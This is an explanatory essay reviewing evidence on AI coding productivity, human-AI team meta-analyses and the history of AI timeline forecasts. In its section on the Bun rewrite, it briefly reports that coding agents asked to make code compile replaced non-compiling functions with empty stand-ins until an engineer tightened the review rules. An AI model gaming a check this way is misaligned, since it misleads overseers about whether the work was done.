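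To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using it. To account for other changes at the company, they used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a comparison group. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as she used it more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, the evidence that AI raised output is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much.

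AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers, unlike in the customer support study, where the least skilled gained most. Managers' output rose more, by 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again.

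There is little sign that people gamed the measure, although the public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made each one smaller. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, but the share that undid earlier changes didn't rise.

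Those measures would show a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros AI, which covers 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted in that data, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

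The company in the study was also close to an ideal customer for AI. It put no limit on AI spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From written code to used software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI use it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

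| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards finished software. Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. A release may now include more than it used to, so the last row could understate the growth in developers' output.

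Demirer and colleagues' data on four app marketplaces show whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

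AI laboratories often measure their own progress in code. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. His argument assumes that each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, which looks doubtful because the number of lines per commit rose about sixfold in the table above. Anthropic also sells the tool, and even if its figures for the amount and authorship of code are exactly right, they don't measure the code's value.

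Developers may also use AI to build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high. The research group Epoch AI treats estimates of the time that coding agents save as an upper bound on the gain in productivity, because without AI, engineers would have built less, or something different, rather than all the same things more slowly.

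Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also thought in hindsight that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group.

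### Why faster coding doesn't make everything faster

Much of the gap between writing code and releasing software comes from the rest of the job. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 60 of them spent on coding and 40 on everything else, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The release now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so the whole job goes about 2.2 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the release would still take 40 hours, and the job could never go more than 2.5 times as fast.

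The formula gives the 1.3 in the table's last row if producing commits accounts for 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster. Nobody measured that 36%, but it isn't absurd. The formula also assumes that more code can never make up for less human work at the later stages. Demirer and colleagues allow for some substitution between the two and estimate an elasticity of 0.25. This is far below 1, the value that separates complements from substitutes, so AI and human effort are strong complements in the data so far.

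This could be good news for programmers. Before AI, someone who could do the other 40 hours of work in half the time would have cut the release from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. Now she would cut it from 46 hours to 26, a saving of 43%. Skill at deciding what to build and checking that it works is now worth more, because those tasks take up most of the time.

But that holds only while those tasks need a person. Suppose agents learn to do 30 of the 40 hours of work too, also ten times faster. The release then takes 19 hours, including ten of human work, and each of those ten hours is more valuable than before. Once agents can do that work too, the release takes ten hours of agent time and no human time, and the firm won't pay a person more than it would cost to have agents do the same work. Korinek and Suh found the same rise and fall in wages as automation spreads through an economy.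 An elasticity estimated from today's tools doesn't show when the fall would come, because the timing depends on which stages the next tools can do. Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if AI produces code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages.

Even before that point, if agents make releases 2.2 times as fast, people must want 2.2 times as much software to keep the same number of programmers busy. The app stores aren't encouraging, although they are only part of the market.

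### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had more than 535,000 lines of Zig code and gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days with one engineer in charge, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. That is $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work, well below what an experienced American software engineer earns.

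Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. At peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling and worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed on six platforms.

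Sumner monitored all this and changed the process when it went wrong. Early on, the agents used version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins, so he gave the reviewing agents a stricter rule. These episodes suggest that the agents would have done worse without him, though he didn't run them alone to find out.

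The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and removed 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before release, so he is not a neutral source. But outsiders can check some of his claims. He reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any official release.

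Few programming projects suit agents as well as this port. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests made more than a million checks on whether it did. Sumner had therefore settled what to build, the hardest question in many software projects, before the agents started. He says the realistic alternative to the port was to keep fixing the old version's bugs one by one, so the agents didn't take a year's work away from three engineers.

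### Who reviews the code

Sumner's work on Bun is an extreme version of what many programmers now do, which is to specify a task, review the result and take responsibility for it. At the company that set out to double its output, AI took on much of the review, even though that would be the obvious place for people to remain essential. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. More human review filled part of the gap, but AI filled most of it. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were also brief, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

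Public code shows the same tendency. In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), only 44% of 268 merged pull requests by agents had a human reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code, whose work one would expect to need more checking, got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

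Human review may not have been catching much, which would explain why the company's share of reverted changes didn't rise as people reviewed less. But review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works. A team that stops reading its own code may not notice that it understands the code less until something breaks that the agents can't fix. The study followed the company for less than a year after the target, and for only a few months with agents writing most of its code, so a slow loss of understanding might not have shown up yet.

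Responsibility is harder to hand over to agents than code review. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried out the new version himself and then merged a million new lines into Bun. He had read a lot of the code, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes. Companies may well want a person to answer for their software long after agents can write and review it, but one person can answer for the work of many agents.

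## Two meta-analyses of human-AI experiments

A meta-analysis averages the results of every experiment that meets fixed criteria. This leaves less room to pick whichever group suits an argument about human-AI teams, whether radiologists, chess players, support agents or programmers. Thomas Malone, who argued for teams in MIT's 2020 brief, has since co-written two meta-analyses that test his argument. In both, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the human-AI pair did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

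### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. Their search covered January 2020 to June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments. The experiments produced 370 results to average, because many tried several arrangements or measured performance in several ways.

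Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

In the review, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If people alone averaged 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a gain of that size would raise the average to 76.4. But people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this "our most surprising finding".

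The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People in the second group still gained more from AI than people did on average, since a better AI helps a person more and leaves the person less to improve.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design, and AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

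| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The results also varied with the kind of task. Compared with the better partner working alone, g was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 comes from only 34 results and could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work is easier to divide. One partner can supply the idea for a picture and the other can fill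 in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked one.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The figure of 0.64 may be too high, since the researchers found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy. If anything, the synergy test is slightly biased against teams, because researchers pick the better partner after seeing the results, and a lucky score can make a partner look better than it is.

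### An update run by AI agents

The first review covered mostly older kinds of AI. Its authors hoped for better results from generative AI, which suits creative tasks because it can write text and make images. Partly to keep up with the new studies, Vaccaro and colleagues built AutoAnalysis, a set of AI agents that carry out a meta-analysis and repeat it on a schedule.

The researchers began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For each paper that qualifies, the software finds the papers it cites and the papers that cite it, then repeats the search from any new ones that qualify. By October the search had produced 15,495 records. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the full papers, kept 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

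The 420 papers gave 1,955 results, more than five times as many as the first review had. Hardly any of the studies had been in that review, but the pattern was the same:

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second figure | 370 | 171 |

Generative AI has clearly not made synergy normal, but the −0.35 figure doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Its confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the earlier figure, and the two reviews used different rules for including experiments. Results again varied enormously between experiments, and leaving out the eight most unusual of the 54 behind this figure changes it to −0.20.

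Only those 54 experiments, out of 451, measured the AI alone. In the rest, researchers could tell whether AI had helped people, but not whether adding a person had improved on the AI's own performance. The 54 may be unusual, because researchers can test the AI alone only on tasks it can do without a person.

Pairs did better relative to both people alone and the better partner alone when they divided the work into different subtasks. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing a team, but it is tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Such findings can be fragile. For example, whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone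 in the 2026 one.

The checks on the software were small. The researchers and an auditing agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each reviewed 30 papers at each stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the software's decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. That is encouraging, but if one paper in 15 contained a mistake, a sample of 30 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of including none of them.

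Newer models are probably scarce in the data, because the software accepts only peer-reviewed studies, and running and publishing an experiment can easily take a year or more. So the models that reviewed these studies were probably much more capable than most of those in the experiments. A stronger AI would raise the standard the pair has to beat, and it isn't obvious that the pair would improve as fast.

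### How often the pair must choose correctly

A good AI is hard to improve on, as a simple example shows. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the AI is right in 18, only the person is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2.

If the pair keeps every answer on which the two agree, the person can make a difference only in the 26 cases where they disagree. If the pair always sides with the AI, it gets 18 of those right, or 69%, and its overall accuracy is 90%. To beat the AI, the pair must settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. Settling them by coin toss would lower its overall accuracy to 85%.

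If the AI is right 99% of the time, it is right in about 96% of the disagreements. Out of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 198 and only the person is right in 8. Even if the person corrects the AI in all 8 cases where only she is right, wrongly overruling it in just 5% of the 198 adds about ten errors, and the pair does worse than the AI alone.

The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the fake reviews and the birds, if errors were independent there too. On fake reviews, the pair needed to settle 69% of disagreements correctly to beat the AI, and settled about 60% correctly. On birds, it needed 61% to beat the person and got about 86%. The required share was a little lower for birds, but most of the difference came from how well people chose. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation, although the errors may not have been independent.

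Errors often do overlap. A blurred image is hard for everyone, and a language model has learned from text by people who may share the user's assumptions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both partners are wrong as

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *r* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The table applies this to a person who is right 80% of the time.

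| AI's accuracy | Error correlation | Cases of disagreement | Share the pair must settle correctly | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 26% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 92% |
| 99% | 0 | 21% | 96% | 99.8% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a pair that resolved every disagreement correctly would be only two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, at 90%. This is because the person, though as accurate as before, is now rarely right when the AI is wrong.

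### Conditions for synergy

Guo and colleagues also argue that when the correlation between two partners' errors exceeds a certain limit, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better partner. They checked this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition program. Pairs below the limit gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance.

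The short formula for the limit is an approximation for equally good partners who do little better than guessing. For the 90% AI and the 80% person, it gives a correlation of 3.1, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The limit also doesn't cover pairs who discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither had at the start. It is more useful as evidence that shared errors matter than for predicting whether a given team will work.

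Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a simpler condition that holds for partners of any accuracy. It again assumes that the pair keeps any answer on which the partners agree. The pair then beats both partners if and only if the partner it overrules in a disagreement is usually wrong, both when that partner is the AI and when it is the person.

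The proof is close to bookkeeping. Every time the person overrules the AI, the pair gains a case if the AI was wrong and loses one if it was right:

pair's accuracy = AI's accuracy + good overrulings − bad overrulings.

In the example with the 90% AI, suppose the person overrules it in 10 of the 26 disagreements. If she is right in 6 of those 10, the pair scores 90 + 6 − 4 = 92%. If she is right in only 4, it scores 88%. The same calculation starting from the person's accuracy gives the other half of the condition.

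### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can fail to meet this condition by trusting the AI too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting its advice when it is wrong, which reduces the number of good overrulings, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right, which adds bad overrulings. A pair performs exactly as well as the AI alone if the person always accepts the advice, and exactly as well as the person alone if she always rejects it. Synergy requires people to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. A general warning to trust the AI less will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

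Campagner and colleagues counted both mistakes in seven datasets from medical studies. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct advice rejected | Right answer dropped for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 238 | 21 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 102 | 12 |
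| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 649 | 75 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 350 | 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 9 | 5 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 345 | 141 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 251 | 540 |

Synergy appeared only in the last three rows, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. The 2024 review found the same pattern. In the four failures, clinicians rejected correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. This suggests that they overruled the AI too readily and, because it was usually right, missed many correct answers. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

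The clinicians may have stuck to their first diagnosis because they had already committed to it. Campagner and colleagues recommend having people decide before they see the AI's advice, so that they keep thinking for themselves. This probably protects against over-reliance, but judging by these figures, it may lower accuracy when the AI is better than the person at the task.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight, and they double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had seen. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general model of this double-counting in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the effect of improving the AI depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has.

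If there is little overlap, the pair does best at first, and later the AI does best alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, so a hospital should withhold it until it improves. With a lot of overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and the hospital should switch directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases the AI eventually does best alone, as engines did in chess. But this assumes that AI keeps improving while people never get better at using it. Training people to use it well would delay the point at which the AI does best alone.

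Even a perfect reasoner faces a difficulty if she doesn't know how good the AI is at the task in front of her. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can be sure that using it will improve on her own estimates. In their basic model the answer is

*c* < *s* × *n*.

Here *c* is the greatest overlap between her errors and the AI's that she considers possible, and *s* is the weakest link between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible (both are covariances). The last term, *n*, is the share of the variation in her own estimates that comes from error. If *s* is 0.4 and *n* is a quarter, *c* must be below 0.1. The better her own estimates are, the smaller *n* is, and the less overlap she can tolerate. If she knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would help her, however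 much her errors overlapped with the AI's.

Byun and Wilder found that people's errors on forecasting and social-science questions tended to correlate with those of language models. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### An inventory game that teams won

Some teams do meet the condition. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people in a classroom manage the stock of a clothing product in games based on real sales from the retailer H&M. In each period, the player decided how many items to order without knowing future demand or exactly when the order would arrive. The score is profit as a share of what the player would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

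| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues found that human-AI teams outperformed the better of the human or the AI working alone by about 10%. They had preregistered their hypotheses, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The result depended on who made the final decision, since a model that made it with occasional human guidance did no better than a model working alone.

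The players' corrections often made sense. Some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes missed this, and the players corrected it. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer. The model could reason about all these things too, but it didn't make mistakes at the same times as the players.

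Teams can have a higher average score than both the average person and the AI even if no team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the teams average 55. Baek and colleagues showed that this couldn't be the whole explanation by comparing the distributions of scores. For example, if 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 10% of teams do, then at least 60% of people must have gained from working together. The actual minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

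By this stricter standard, the average gain across the three games was about 0.02 instead of 0.05, and it was clearly above zero in only one game. But the standard is demanding, because nobody knows in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

The "person alone" also had a formula to help, so the experiment tests what a language model adds to a person who already has software. The result may not last, because a stronger model might notice the missing orders by itself. Baek and colleagues' wider tests used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash. For now, the game shows that synergy is possible when the partners are about equally good and the person can see something the AI has overlooked.

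### Short experiments and real work

One objection to the meta-analyses is that their experiments don't resemble most work. In the 2024 review, about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Those three had an average g of 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The review also left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, where one might expect a partner to help most. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements researchers chose may not represent how people use AI in practice.

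This reply is strong where work can be divided. In the report-writing example, the pair beat the AI because the person did only the checking. An experiment in which both wrote whole reports and the person chose between them would not have shown this benefit. The 2026 finding about the division of labour also supports the reply.

The reply is much weaker for a doctor with a diagnostic program or a bank officer with a credit score. Like the participants, they often look at a case, see the AI's answer and make the final decision. The experiments are short, and people might learn with practice when to trust the software, but it would take a longer trial to show that.

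Accuracy isn't all that matters at work, and other factors can count for or against including a person. Suppose she overrules the AI in ways that add ten errors costing $100 each but prevent one that would have cost $10,000. The pair is less accurate than the AI alone but $9,000 better off. But most of the experiments ignore her wages, which may exceed the value of a small gain in accuracy.

Malone told MIT Sloan that it would be wrong to give up on collaboration. He thinks firms should redesign the whole process instead of just handing some steps to AI. That is sensible advice, but it is a more modest claim than that teams are generally better, and it is harder to refute because anyone can blame a team's failure on bad design. Vaccaro's suggestion is easier to test. She says organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised trials comparing people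 alone, AI alone and the two together. A firm would have to repeat the trial when a new model came out, because AI alone might have improved more than the pair.

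## The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away

The only evidence Malone and colleagues gave for their long timeline was that human-level AI had seemed 20 years away for 60 years. They thought a 20-year forecast was very unlikely to be right this time. But the best-known early forecasts varied more than this claim suggests.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years computers would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person after five minutes. His forecast was for fifty years rather than twenty, and it was not quite a forecast of human-level AI, because passing for a person for five minutes takes much less than doing all the intellectual work that people do.

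In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts in work for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people and machines to divide the work by comparative advantage, with people keeping jobs that involved rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem-solving. He therefore expected people to keep a role despite a short timeline, whereas the brief bases that role on a long one.

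Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. People more often quote a forecast of three to eight years that Life magazine attributed to him in 1970. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other mistakes, such as calling Turing "Ronald".

The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions fit the stereotype best. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines able to take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, 24 years away.

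### Ninety-five dated predictions

Malone and colleagues took their 20-year figure from a review of such forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that two Singularity Institute researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, so a prediction of "between 2020 and 2060" counts the same as a certain prediction of 2040. He had to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. If a prediction gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median member's prediction. Some predictions gave a date only for AI somewhat below or above human level, and he used those dates unchanged.

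Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They classed 62 as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The spread was similar among the 15 predictions that had already failed. Still, forecasters' dates were often fifty years apart.

The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

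The brief described the most common range as an average. Armstrong and Sotala reported that forecasts of around 20 years were the most common, but 61 of the 95 forecasts fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. For example, if four forecasters say 20 years, three say 40 and three say 80, the most common answer is 20, but the median is 40 and the average is 44.

### A misread spreadsheet

The brief also repeated Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Its eight possible entries included "expert authority", "causal model" and "philosophical argument". "Expert authority" appeared 62 times, exactly the number of predictions they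 had classed as expert. Both accepted the correction.

An AI researcher who explained his forecast with a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on what experts told him could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article, was among the experts, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Five people, including Good, were in both groups.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field:

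| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The stereotype fits futurists and people who had chosen to work on AGI much better than it fits AI researchers in general. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the last row makes an average of 20 years very hard to believe, because the 22% of forecasts that were more than 75 years ahead add at least 16.5 years to the average by themselves.

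The correction leaves the spread of dates unchanged. It removes the evidence that experts knew no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they knew more.

### Who made it into the database

Forecasts that people choose to publish are a poor sample of what researchers believe. Someone who thinks human-level AI is near has more reason to work on it, and a date 20 years away makes a better headline than one 100 years away. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the tendency to publish short forecasts moves the median earlier by less than ten years, and that sampling from groups that are already optimistic can move it earlier by about twenty.

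Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the same collection. Forty-six came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection contained only three forecasts from the years between 1971 and 1992, a third of the brief's 60 years, and all three were based on trends in computing power.

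Muehlhauser concludes that the famous excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. Many researchers had learned from the failures of the 1960s. The term "AI winter" comes from 1984, when a panel of senior AI scientists warned that inflated expectations could lead to one.

A 1972 survey is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the computer scientist Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group was right, since AI had not reached that level by 2022.

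Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to Michie's survey, with a median of fifty years until human-level AI, longer than in almost every other survey up to 2015. The database held only eleven other predictions from before 1980, and it counted the whole survey as a single prediction. Grace concludes that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but did not keep saying "twenty years" every year. Michie's report gives little detail about how respondents were chosen, and they seem to have had only five answers to pick from. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the claim that human-level AI has always seemed twenty years away.

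### What failed forecasts can prove

Even if most forecasters really had said 20 years all along, their failures wouldn't show that human-level AI is many decades away. Until it arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, and most of those will be short ones, because the dates of most long ones are still in the future. A forecast made in 1972 that it would take 80 years can't be proved too optimistic before 2052. Armstrong and Sotala were bound to find more failed forecasts of 20 years than of 80, even if both were equally bad.

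Suppose a forecaster says every 20 years, starting in 1960, that human-level AI is 20 years away. His forecasts of 1960, 1980 and 2000 would all have failed by 2020, but his 2020 forecast would be right if human-level AI arrives in 2040. A critic in 2020 would have seen the same three failures whether it was going to arrive in 2040 or 2140, so he couldn't have used them to tell which was true.

The failures do show that the forecasters were bad at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. That is a good reason to be less confident in any date, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves called for much more uncertainty in every timeline. More uncertainty means taking both earlier and later dates more seriously, but Malone and colleagues applied it only to short forecasts. They dismissed 20 years because experts had been wrong before, then gave their own expert opinion that it would likely take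 many decades. Given experts' poor record, the forecast from these three MIT experts is probably unreliable too.

### Seventy years without success

One can estimate the chance of human-level AI without relying on anyone's forecast, by using only the fact that researchers have tried for 70 years and not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the share of successes. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

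1 / (*n* + 2).

Count each year since 1956, when AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College, as one attempt. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72. If that year also fails, the chance for the following year is 1 in 73, and so on. The chance that all of the next 20 years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91,

or 78%, because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 22% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. The chance doesn't reach 50% until another 71 years have passed, in about 2097.

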